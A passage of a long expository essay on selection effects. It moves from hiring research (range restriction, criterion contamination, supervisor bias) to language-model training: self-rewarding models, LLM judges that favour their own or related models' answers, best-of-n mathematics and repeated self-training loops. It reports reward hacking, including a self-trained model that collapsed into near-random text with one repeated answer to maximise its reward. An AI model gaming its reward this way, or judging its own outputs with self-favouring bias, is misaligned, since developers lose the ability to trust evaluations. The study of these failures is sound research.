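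- **Joining.** People with more similar personalities went on to join more similar occupations. Occupational distance ran from 0, for the same occupation, to 4, for entirely different fields. Two people who were ten points further apart in personality ended up only 0.015 further apart in occupation between 2005 and 2009.
- **Leaving.** Those who left an occupation had been slightly less like those who stayed. From 2005 to 2009, the average distance was 22.85 between two people who stayed and 22.90 between one who stayed and one who left. The largest gap in any period was 0.35.
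- **Staying.** Among people who kept their occupations, those in the same one were about 0.45 points closer in 2009 than those in entirely different fields, after adjustment for their distance in 2005.

All three effects were statistically significant in every period, which is unsurprising with millions of pairs. The first two existed before people moved, so socialization in the new job can't have caused them. Rossetti and colleagues interpret the third as people growing more alike on the job.

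That interpretation is doubtful, because a constant gap would give nearly the same result. Each extra point of distance in 2005 predicted only 0.37 points in 2009, since people change and answer inconsistently. Suppose people in the same occupation were 0.60 points closer than others in 2005 and still 0.60 closer in 2009. The adjustment would remove only 0.37 × 0.60, or 0.22, and the remaining 0.38 would look like convergence. The same rough calculation for 2005 to 2017 gives 0.39, more than the 0.33 that Rossetti and colleagues observed. The period from 2009 to 2013 was the only one in which the observed effect was clearly larger than a constant gap would produce.

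The study is therefore better evidence that similar people enter similar work than that similar work makes people alike. But it doesn't separate people's choice of occupation from employers' choice of whom to hire, so it doesn't show how much of the sorting is due to hiring.

### How much hiring narrows a workforce

The studies differ on which traits narrow. Extraversion narrowed most in the Korean companies, varied more with length of service in Denton's bookstores, and hardly differed between European organizations. Bradley-Geist and Landis found homogeneity on every scale except sensing–intuition, but D'Amato and Michaelides found that this scale differed the most, or nearly the most, between organizations. In the German data, people sorted themselves into occupations by openness, agreeableness and neuroticism in every period, but not by conscientiousness. Employers may want different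 things, or the effects may be too small for studies of this size to rank.

Comparing organizations also misses any narrowing they share. If every employer turned away disorganized applicants, employees everywhere would vary less than applicants, but no company would stand out. Researchers can detect this only by comparing employees with applicants, as studies of range restriction do. The average that Oh, Mendoza and Le cite for personality traits implies that the spread of employees' scores is about 90% of the spread among applicants. That figure may overstate the usual narrowing if it comes largely from companies that hired on personality tests.

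Skills, which employers select for more directly, show a clearer change. In *Firms and Skills*, Håkanson, Lindqvist and Vlachos (2021) tracked cognitive and noncognitive skills across Swedish firms from 1986 to 2008. Workers at the same firm became more alike in skill in all major industries, especially manufacturing, while differences between firms grew. Cognitive differences between firms grew partly because highly skilled workers moved into information and communications technology. Hiring standards may not have caused the narrowing within firms, since a manufacturer that contracts out its cleaning and catering also ends up with a more uniform staff.

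A reasonable estimate is that hiring removes about a tenth or less of the spread in applicants' personalities, and that most companies' employees are only a few percent less varied in personality than employees elsewhere. Hiring seems to narrow personality more than departures do, though that comparison depends on the three Korean companies. Workforces do narrow, but much less than Schneider's theory might suggest, and each new group of applicants comes from outside the company with its variety largely intact.

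## When those who select also judge success

Restriction of range makes a good hiring test look weak. Employers can also overestimate a poor test if the measure of success shares its errors. Suppose an interviewer overrates confident talkers and later, as their supervisor, rates their work. The ratings will agree with the interview scores even if confident talkers do no better than anyone else. Such a criterion is self-referential because it comes from the same source as the score it is supposed to check. The Army Air Forces avoided this in 1943 by withholding the men's stanines from the flying schools.

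### Contamination and deficiency

In 1950 the psychologists Brogden and Taylor classified the ways a criterion, or measure of success, can go wrong. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), adapts their list. Two of the four faults are criterion deficiency, where the measure leaves out something that matters to success, and criterion contamination, where it includes something that doesn't. The text's example of contamination is a supervisor who rates an employee's decision making after learning that the employee got a top score on a reasoning test.

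The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) finds both faults in training grades, which the US military had long used to check its aptitude test. The grades came largely from written tests, so they depended more on verbal ability than the jobs did, and they could miss skills such as handling equipment. A recruit who reads well would do better on both the aptitude test and the training exams, so the two would agree partly for a reason that has little to do with the job. According to the council, contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the predictor, as verbal ability is with the aptitude test.

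A deficient criterion, one that leaves out part of the job, can also make a test look more valid than it is. Among Marine riflemen, an aptitude score correlated .51 with performance in land navigation but only .13 with live rifle fire and .02 with throwing hand grenades. The test would look about four times as valid if the criterion were navigation alone than if it were shooting alone. The gap is partly due to the shooting scores being less reliable, but after allowing for that, the correlations are still about .60 for navigation and .19 for shooting.

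### How a shared error raises validity

A little algebra shows how much a shared error can matter. Let Q be true performance, X the hiring score and Y the later rating, each with a variance of 1, and split the score and the rating into a part that follows true performance and an error:

X = a·Q + √(1 − a²)·E

Y = b·Q + √(1 − b²)·F

Here a is the true validity of the hiring score, b is the accuracy of the rating, and E and F are errors unrelated to Q. Let c be the correlation between the two errors. Multiplying X by Y and averaging gives the validity that the employer observes:

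r = a·b + c·√[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

The score and the rating agree partly because both reflect performance (a·b) and partly because they share errors (the rest). Raising c raises the observed validity without changing a. The table gives results for ratings that correlate .60 with true performance.

| True validity of the hiring score | Unrelated errors (c = 0) | c = .3 | c = .6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .00 | .24 | .48 |
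| .30 | .18 | .41 | .64 |
| .50 | .30 | .51 | .72 |

When a test's errors are unrelated to the errors in the ratings, noise in the ratings makes the test look less valid than it is. If the two correlate .3, a test with a true validity of .30 appears to have a validity of .41, and a worthless test appears to have .24. A useful test whose errors the ratings don't share appears to have only .18, so an employer comparing it with the worthless test would pick the worthless one.

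The correction for restriction of range doesn't fix this. If the employer hires the top 30% by a score with a true validity of .30 and an apparent validity of .41, the correlation among those hired will be about .22. The correction then raises it to .41 rather than .30, because the formula doesn't separate shared mistakes from real prediction.

### Supervisors who like, expect and hire

Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, looked for shared errors in a real validation study. Supervisors rated new employees after one month and again after five months. The ratings were very strongly associated with how much supervisors liked an employee, independent of the employee's ability.

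Other influences on the ratings changed over time. Supervisors' expectations about an employee's qualifications were correlated with the ratings after one month but not after five, probably because supervisors had seen the person work by then. Ethnicity had no association with the early ratings, but after five months supervisors gave significantly higher ratings to employees of their own ethnic group. Waiting longer to rate people therefore removed one source of contamination but introduced another. There was no evidence of bias by sex.

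When Lefkowitz and Battista controlled for these influences, their estimates of the tests' validity fell substantially, as the formula predicts if the influences affect both test scores and ratings. But supervisors may also like people because they do good work. If so, controlling for liking removes some real differences in performance along with the bias, and the drop in validity overstates the contamination.

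Selection and rating are linked more directly when supervisors rate people they helped hire. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes a 1988 field study by Schoorman in a large public-sector organization. Compared with employees they had no part in hiring, supervisors gave higher ratings to those they had helped hire and wanted, and lower ratings to those whose hiring they had taken part in but disagreed with. The second effect was weaker. Psychologists call this escalation bias, the tendency to stand by an earlier decision more than later evidence justifies.

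Schoorman had no outside measure of the employees' work, so the supervisors may have been good at spotting talent. Angelovski and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to rule this out. Participants playing employees read a two-page business case and answered two questions about it. Each manager then rated one employee they had recommended for hiring, one they had passed over and one they had no say about. Three outside experts graded the same answers. Compared with the experts' grades, the managers' ratings were too high for the people they had chosen or too low for those they had passed over in all four versions of the experiment. Giving managers a financial stake, or having them do the task first, made them harsher toward both groups, so the bias shifted from overrating the people they had chosen to underrating those they had passed over.

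Coworkers also rated the answers, and in three of the four versions their ratings leaned the same way as the manager's. They had no hiring decision to defend, but they knew whom the manager had chosen and gave that more weight than their own reading of the answers. A second opinion therefore adds little when the person giving it already knows who was selected.

### Models that score their own training data

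A developer can give both jobs to one language model. In the best-known early example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each one three scores out of five. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, then trained the next model on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more probable relative to the other. That model wrote and graded the data for one more round.

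GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, so the reported gains did not depend on the model's own grades. The model's win rate rose from 9.94% before any self-rewarding to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan, Pang and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge.

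But GPT-4 is also a language model and may share some of the trained model's preferences. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found limited gains from the same method on a smaller model, Mistral-7B. It suggests that some of the apparent improvement may not be real, because the method favors longer answers.

In later work, the model still scores itself, but what it scores has changed. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two such methods. Meta-Rewarding also has the model compare its own judgments and trains it to judge better, and a version for mathematics grades each step of a solution.

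The clearest demonstration of the risk comes from mathematics, where a developer can check self-assigned rewards against the true answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem 32 times, treated its most common answer as correct, and rewarded every solution that agreed with it. At its peak, this method did about as well as reinforcement learning with the true answers on two of three training sets. On the third, harder set, it reached about 75% of the final performance of training on true answers. In all three cases, accuracy on separate test problems roughly doubled.

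On the harder set, accuracy then collapsed after about 400 to 600 training steps, just as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. All 32 answers agreed, so the reward was close to its maximum. In terms of the formula, the selecting score was also the measure of success, so their errors correlated perfectly. Their agreement was no evidence of true validity, which had fallen to almost zero. This was also an extreme narrowing of the model's final answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known answers was enough to tell when to stop training.

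*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that such collapses are frequent in self-rewarding training and reduces them by taking the reward from a source other than the current model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, with theoretical guarantees for a version that rewards each answer by the log-probability the model itself assigns to it. Training on this reward narrows the model by design. If the change in log-odds between two answers exactly matches their difference in reward, each round squares the answers' probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% would move to 69% and 31% after one round and to about 83% and 17% after two. This narrowing is useful if the model's most likely answers are its best ones, and harmful otherwise.

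### Judges that favor related models

Using a separate model as the judge avoids the most obvious circularity, but the judge may still overrate its own answers or those of other models from the same developer. High scores alone don't prove this bias, since those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with independent "gold" judgments of the same answers. Another approach is to have different judges score the same answer.

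Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The largest gap was 2.94 places, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the smallest was 0.32, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Opus 5's gap was 0.97, almost as large as it could have been, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second and Opus ranked them first almost every time.

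Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't known which were medically best. But the judges' rankings can't all be right, because the average place among eight answers is always 4.5 and the judges put their own answers at about 3.4 on average. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced this bias by only 0.09 places, which suggests that they respond to something in the text and not to the name. Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference.

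Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured favoritism within model families, using judges that never saw their own answers. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers in pairs. Each family's answers scored between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points higher with their own family's judge than with the other judges. The Yi judge's favoritism was easy to miss because Yi's answers were the weakest. It gave them 49.7% of the available points, about what it gave other families' answers, while the other three judges gave them only 42.1%.

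The lift did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgments of the same pairs, and much of it correlated with how predictable the text was to the judge. The lift can also change results. When one judge on a panel came from the same family as a competitor, 18.5% of outcomes differed from a balanced panel's.

Only some models favor their own answers when judging. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after controlling for quality, but hardly any in two weaker Claude models, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family.

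The most relevant case for training on selected outputs is a judge that grades a model trained on the judge's own text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two base models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the same three models judge the resulting student models. Their score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average win rate under the related and unrelated judges. If each student won 60% of its comparisons under its related judge and 40% under the other, the score would be 20%.

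| Models that wrote the training data and judged | Mistral-7B student | Qwen-2.5-14B student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row may mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judge each other's students fairly, or that their preferences are too similar for either to favor its own. The score measures disagreement between judges, so it can't detect a bias they share.

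The extreme case is evaluating a model with the same reward that selected its training data. The selected outputs score highly by construction, so a model trained to imitate them should score highly too, whether or not the reward is any good. *BiasReducer* (2026), which edits reward models to remove biases and trains small models on the result, separates selection from evaluation. Claude Sonnet 5 grades the trained models' answers but has no part in the editing, best-of-n selection or training.

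### Scoring on the same customers

Shared error can come from chance as well as from judges. Online companies test changes on randomly chosen customers, but the outcome they care about, such as how much a customer spends over several years, takes too long to measure. So they decide using a proxy they can measure sooner, which they choose by how well it matched the slow outcome in past experiments.

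Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, examined 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the online retailer Zalando. He ranked the proxies on some of the experiments, then used others to test whether high-ranked proxies led to better decisions. For the simplest ranking method, the rank correlation between a proxy's score and its payoff was .562 when the same customers supplied both the decision and the payoff, and .249 when different customers supplied each. Both tests excluded the experiments used for ranking, so the shared customers alone inflated the correlation by a factor of 2.26.

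The inflation is easiest to see if no change has any real effect. Some proxies will still pass the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors by luck, and those will be 2.34 standard errors too high on average. If the same customers also happen to spend more, the slow outcome will be too high as well. For the typical proxy in this archive, the apparent payoff was 0.83 standard errors when the proxy and the slow outcome were measured on the same customers, and practically zero when they were measured on separate customers.

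However, Provenzano argues against simply subtracting the shared error when choosing a proxy. Two metrics share more error if customers who score high on one also score high on the other. At Zalando, proxies that shared more error with the slow outcome tended to be better. The rank correlation between shared error and proxy quality, measured without that error, was .65. Suppose the covariance of true effects with the slow outcome is 1.0 for proxy A and 0.8 for proxy B, and shared error adds 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B, making the observed covariances 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting exactly the right amount of error shrinks the gap between A and B from 0.8 to 0.2 but doesn't reduce the noise from having few experiments. A company would therefore need sixteen times as many experiments to rank A above B as reliably as before.

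In simulations based on the archive, the uncorrected method ranked 82% of proxy pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the strongest correction that usually gave a usable score. But in simulations without shared error, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60%. It had done well only because the shared error happened to favor good proxies. If a company tested misleading headlines, the error might instead favor clicks, a bad proxy for purchases, because customers who click more generally buy more, while a misleading headline raises clicks and lowers purchases.

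A judge that shares a source with the selecting score can still be useful for selecting outputs, as long as something else checks the result. The self-training by Shafayat and colleagues worked at first because an answer is more often right when the model agrees with itself. It is a mistake to use that same agreement as evidence that the training succeeded.

### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if its errors are unrelated to those of the selecting score, which means c = 0 in the formula. New data make a check independent only when the shared error comes from chance. Using new customers solved the problem at Zalando because their random variation was unrelated to that of the first group. But a judge's preferences are the same on every prompt, so testing a model on new questions with the same judge doesn't remove the bias.

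Using a judge from another model family removes favoritism toward one family but not the tastes all families share. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling the length of an answer to a medical question was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Longer answers may be more complete, but if the association partly reflects bias, most of the judges probably share it, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it. If a reward model learned from a group's ratings, those people will also tend to repeat its mistakes when they evaluate the trained model.

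The best checks have different causes of error from the reward: a program that runs the code, an answer key the model never trained on, or experts who grade without knowing which outputs the reward selected. Experimenters can build in such a check by holding back a separate "gold" reward. A check loses some of its independence each time a developer uses it to make a choice. Shafayat and colleagues use problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, which makes those problems part of the selection, so the accuracy they report afterward should come from another set. A developer with a good check should also use it on some of the rejected outputs, because checking only the kept ones brings back restriction of range.

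## A calculation of one round of best-of-n

The selection formulas from hiring also predict how much one round of best-of-n sampling narrows the outputs for a single prompt and a fixed reward function. The calculations below are original, apart from results credited to named works. They assume that the model draws its n outputs independently and that rewards are normally distributed. They also assume that any other trait changes linearly with reward, with equal scatter at every reward level.

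Spread here means the variation among the outputs a developer would keep by repeating best-of-16 many times on the same prompt, drawing sixteen new outputs each time. A single use keeps only one output, which has no spread. A model that learned its training data perfectly would have the same spread as the repeated procedure.

### The best of n outputs

The best of n outputs has a reward of at most x only if all n outputs do. If the chance of this for one output is F(x), then the chance for the best of n is F(x)ⁿ. The best of sixteen therefore falls below the model's old median reward only once in 65,536 tries.

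For normally distributed rewards, the average of the highest of n rewards is n∫x·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹·φ(x)dx, where φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives this integral in a more general form, and *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics* (Teichroew, 1956) lists such averages for samples of up to twenty. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula used here for the spread.

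| | One output | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (standard deviations above the old mean) | 0 | 1.03 | 1.77 |
| Spread of reward (share of the old standard deviation) | 1.00 | .70 | .54 |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0 | 0.64 | 1.84 |

Best-of-16 is a milder selection than hiring the top sixteenth of a large pool of applicants, because it keeps the best output from every batch, even a poor one. Hiring the top sixteenth would raise the average score by 1.97 standard deviations and leave only .38 of the spread.

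The last row shows how far the distribution of outputs has moved. KL divergence is the average, over the kept outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. An output that scores higher than a fraction u of the model's outputs becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable, and log u averages −1/n among the kept outputs. The result is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. For n = 16, the very best outputs become sixteen times as probable, and a typical kept output about six times.

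Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the formula is exact when rewards vary continuously and no two outputs have the same reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that it is otherwise only an upper limit, though many researchers had treated it as exact. They also prove that, when no two outputs have the same reward, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is less than .0005. The formula is therefore safe to use for long texts but can be far off for one-word answers.

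KL divergence doesn't measure lost diversity. If the reward were an arbitrary number computed from the characters of each text, best-of-16 would still produce a KL divergence of 1.84, but the kept outputs would be as varied as before in every way a reader could notice.

A model can also raise its average reward without reducing the spread of rewards. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each output's old probability by an exponential function of its reward. If rewards are normally distributed, this shifts the distribution upward without changing its width. Raising the average by 1.77 standard deviations this way produces a KL of 1.56, which is lower than the KL of best-of-16. The narrowing of reward in the table therefore comes from keeping only the maximum.

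### What happens to other traits

Best-of-n chooses by reward alone, so the formula for indirect selection gives the remaining spread of any other trait as √(1 − k·ρ²), where ρ is the trait's correlation with reward and k is the share of the reward's variance that selection removed. For n = 16, k is 1 − .54², or about .705.

| Correlation with reward | Shift in average, best of 16 | Remaining spread, best of 4 | Remaining spread, best of 16 |
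|---|---|---|---|
| .71 | 1.25 | .86 | .80 |
| .50 | 0.88 | .93 | .91 |
| .30 | 0.53 | .98 | .97 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A trait that correlates .50 with reward keeps about 91% of its spread. Drawing more outputs hardly changes this, because even if n were so large that every kept output had practically the same reward, the trait would keep √(1 − .25), or about 87%, of its spread. One round therefore barely narrows traits that don't correlate strongly with reward, though the effects of several rounds may add up.

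Averages change much more than spread does. If length correlates .50 with reward, the average kept answer is longer than about 81% of the model's old answers to that prompt. A reader would probably notice that answers were longer well before noticing that they were more alike.

### Half of the gain is error

Now let the reward be the sum of an output's true quality and an error, where the two are unrelated and have equal variances. The error might be a bonus for a confident tone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that with normal distributions, a gain in reward divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances, so here each accounts for half. The table gives the results for best-of-16, with averages in standard deviations of quality.

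| | All outputs | Kept outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 | 2.50 |
| Average quality | 0 | 1.25 |
| Average error | 0 | 1.25 |
| Spread of quality | 1.00 | .80 |
| Correlation of reward with quality | .71 | .48 |
| Correlation of quality with error | 0 | −.54 |

The reward of a kept output overstates its quality by 1.25 on average, although it is unbiased across all outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

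Selection still helps a good deal. The best of sixteen outputs has a higher reward than a fresh output from the same model 94% of the time (16 times in 17), and higher true quality about 83% of the time. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that well-tuned best-of-n achieves the highest possible win rate under mild conditions. They also find that it remains open to reward hacking, where outputs score well by exploiting flaws in the reward.

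### What an auditor would conclude

An auditor who grades only the kept outputs finds a correlation of .48 between reward and quality. The reward seems to explain 23% of the variation in quality, although it explains half across all outputs. The auditor might recommend replacing the reward with another score that looks better only because nobody has selected on it. An employer might replace a good hiring test for the same reason.

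The auditor would also find that confident answers tend to be worse among the selected outputs, with a correlation of −.54. Tone and quality are unrelated among all outputs, but selecting on their sum makes them look negatively correlated, as with technical and social skill in hiring. Removing the bonus for confidence would improve the reward, but an auditor who trusted the −.54 might also penalize confidence. The reward would then favor hesitant answers, even though they are no better.

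If the auditor grades quality on the same scale as the reward, the rewards of the selected outputs look 1.25 points too high. This excess comes from choosing the maximum, so subtracting 1.25 from every score would make the scores of ordinary outputs too low by the same amount. The excess also depends on n, and with best-of-4 it would be only 0.73.

A random sample of outputs, drawn before selection, avoids all three mistakes. Apart from sampling error, the correlation between reward and quality in that sample is .71, tone is unrelated to quality, and the average error is zero. With 200 graded outputs, the standard error of the correlation would be about .035.

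The auditor should also grade some kept outputs, because comparing the two groups shows how much of the gain in reward is a gain in quality. Here the average reward differs by 2.50 and the average quality by 1.25, so half of the gain is real. With 200 outputs in each group, the standard error of the difference in quality would be about .09.

Correcting for restriction of range takes less work than grading a random sample and raises the correlation from .48 back to .71, but grading a random sample can test the correction's assumptions.

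The audit should also compare outputs for the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers from two sizes of Llama model to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5's scores correlated .47 with reference scores overall, but only .27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to one prompt.

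Choosing the answer that GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that was possible with perfect selection. Under the normal model, this percentage should equal the correlation within prompts, which was 27%. Ties may explain much of the shortfall, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and scored both answers the same in 67% of pairs. In a separate test on pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better raised the figure from 21% to 61%. Landesberg recommends that audits report the correlation within prompts, the share of ties and the improvement achieved.

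Ignoring what the answers to a prompt have in common also makes the winner's curse look milder than it is. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) simulates a choice among ten options whose scores have errors with twice the standard deviation of the true values. Half of the variance in true values is common to all ten options, as it might be for ten answers to an easy prompt. When the top score is 3.25, the usual calculation, which shrinks a score according to its noise, gives an expected true value of 0.65. The correct value is 0.40, because selection can't improve the part that all ten options share.

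### When errors have heavy tails

If the error is normally distributed and unrelated to quality, stronger selection always improves the average quality of the chosen outputs. This can fail if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a developer who keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold without limit. If the error is unrelated to quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the kept outputs falls back to the average for all outputs. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept outputs rises without limit.

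An output can get a very high reward through exceptional quality, a huge error in the reward, or some of both. When huge errors are much more common than exceptional quality, nearly every output above a high reward threshold is there because of such an error and has only average quality.

For best-of-n, suppose the reward has no error for 99% of outputs. The other 1% contain a glitch that raises the reward by a random amount, nearly always far more than any difference in quality. If any of the n outputs has a glitch, the one with the largest glitch wins, and its expected quality is average. So the expected gain in quality is the usual gain for the best of n multiplied by .99ⁿ, the chance that no output has a glitch.

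| n | Chance that a glitch wins | Average quality of the kept output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.50 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.23 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.22 |

Best-of-16 does well here, but best-of-256 is hardly better than not selecting. The average reward keeps rising as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues call the point where the true objective starts to fall the "hacking threshold."

This example also shows that random audit samples can miss rare errors. Two hundred random outputs would contain about two glitches, with a 13% chance of containing none, while two hundred outputs kept by best-of-16 would contain about thirty. Rare, large errors are easiest to find among the kept outputs, but the reward's general accuracy can be measured only on a random sample, which is another reason to grade both.

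Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the open reward models they tested. One of these models, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed rewards to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and a search for texts with extreme rewards found no rewards high enough to matter. This suggests the errors were light-tailed too, though neither method could rule out rarer failures.

They consider it more doubtful that error is unrelated to quality. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed and the reward is unbiased at every level of quality, but only middling outputs, those within one standard deviation of the average, have noisy rewards. A very strict threshold then keeps almost nothing except middling outputs with lucky errors. Quality can't rise past one standard deviation, however strict the selection. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but the better of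 these middling outputs need less luck, so the limit is 1.)

Best-of-n can lower average quality at much smaller n if quality rises with reward and then falls. Let u be the fraction of outputs that score below a given output, and let quality be u − u⁹. Quality then rises with reward up to about the 76th percentile and falls to zero at the top. Average quality is .40 without selection, peaks at .50 with best-of-3 and drops to .30 with best-of-16.

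### Pass-or-fail rewards

The normal model doesn't apply when a checker only passes or fails an answer. If a share p of outputs pass, best-of-n returns a passing one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, choosing at random if several pass.

The KL formula also fails here. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which passes. The KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, for any n, but the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

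When the reward is pass or fail, its spread may shrink far more than in the normal model, or it may grow. If half of all outputs pass, best-of-16 reduces the standard deviation of the reward to less than 1% of its old value, because almost every kept output passes. If only 1% pass, best-of-16 raises the pass rate to about 15%. Passes and failures are then more evenly mixed, so the standard deviation more than triples.

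Traits uncorrelated with the reward can also lose most of their spread. Suppose passing and failing answers both average 100 words, but the standard deviation is 10 words for passing answers and 50 for failing ones. Length then has no correlation with the reward. If half of all answers pass, best-of-16 reduces the standard deviation of length from 36 words to about 10. The formula for indirect selection predicts no change, because it assumes that length varies equally among passing and failing answers. The result that one round barely narrows other traits therefore holds only when high-reward outputs vary about as much as low-reward ones.

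When the reward is pass-or-fail, an audit of only the passing answers can miss errors in the checker. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the checker passes 10% of the wrong ones and 90% of the correct ones, rejecting the correct answers written in an unusual notation. An auditor who looks only at passing answers finds that 90% are correct and can estimate how often the checker lets mistakes through. But the passing answers all have the same reward, so the auditor can't calculate a correlation with reward, and none of the correct ones uses the unusual notation. A random sample of 200 outputs would include about ten correct answers that the checker had rejected, enough to show that training on the passing answers would teach the model to avoid that notation.

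## Theorems about repeated rounds

An employer draws each year's applicants from outside the company, so if it hires the best of every four, the spread in the hires' scores is about .70 of the applicants' spread every year. A model that trains on its own selected outputs has no outside supply, so anything one round removes is rarer or missing when the next round begins.

Narrowing can therefore build up over repeated rounds. Several groups of researchers have proved theorems about where such a loop ends. The outcome depends mostly on how many outputs tie for the highest reward and on whether the developer keeps adding original data.

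### Where the loop ends

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from image generators such as Midjourney, which offers a user four pictures for each prompt. The user picks one to enlarge, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures. A later model trained on that dataset learns from selected outputs, even if nobody planned the selection.

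In their mathematical version, a person looks at K outputs from the current model and picks output xₖ with probability

P(pick xₖ) = exp(r(xₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(xⱼ))

where r is the reward. This is gentler than best-of-n, because the best output usually wins but doesn't have to. An output wins against a single rival 73% of the time if its reward is one point higher, and 52.5% of the time if its reward is 0.1 higher. The next model then learns the distribution of picked outputs exactly, which gives

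pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · Hₜ(x)

Here pₜ(x) is the probability of output x after t rounds, and Hₜ(x) is K times the average chance that x wins against K − 1 random rivals. Since no chance exceeds one, no output can become more than K times as probable in a single round. When K is large, luck in the choice of rivals averages out, and the update becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / Eₜ[exp(r)]

Each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r(x)), where r(x) is its reward, and rescales, so t rounds multiply it by exp(t·r(x)). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Ideally, this multiplies each starting probability by exp(r(x)/β) and rescales, which gives the same result as t rounds when β = 1/t. Thirty rounds of selection are therefore ideally equivalent to one reinforcement learning run with β = 1/30, and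 each further round is equivalent to lowering β.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the variance of the reward vanishes if the reward has a maximum, r\*. In each round, the average of exp(r) rises by at least

(K − 1)/K · Varₜ[exp(r)] / exp(r\*)

The average can never exceed exp(r\*), so the increases over all rounds have a finite sum. The variances must then have a finite sum too, so they shrink to zero. In the end, every output has the highest reward that the starting model could reach.

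Hₜ(x) depends on x only through its reward, so two outputs with equal rewards get the same multiplier in every round, and the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If the starting model has some chance of producing a top-reward output, the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to top-reward outputs and rescaled.

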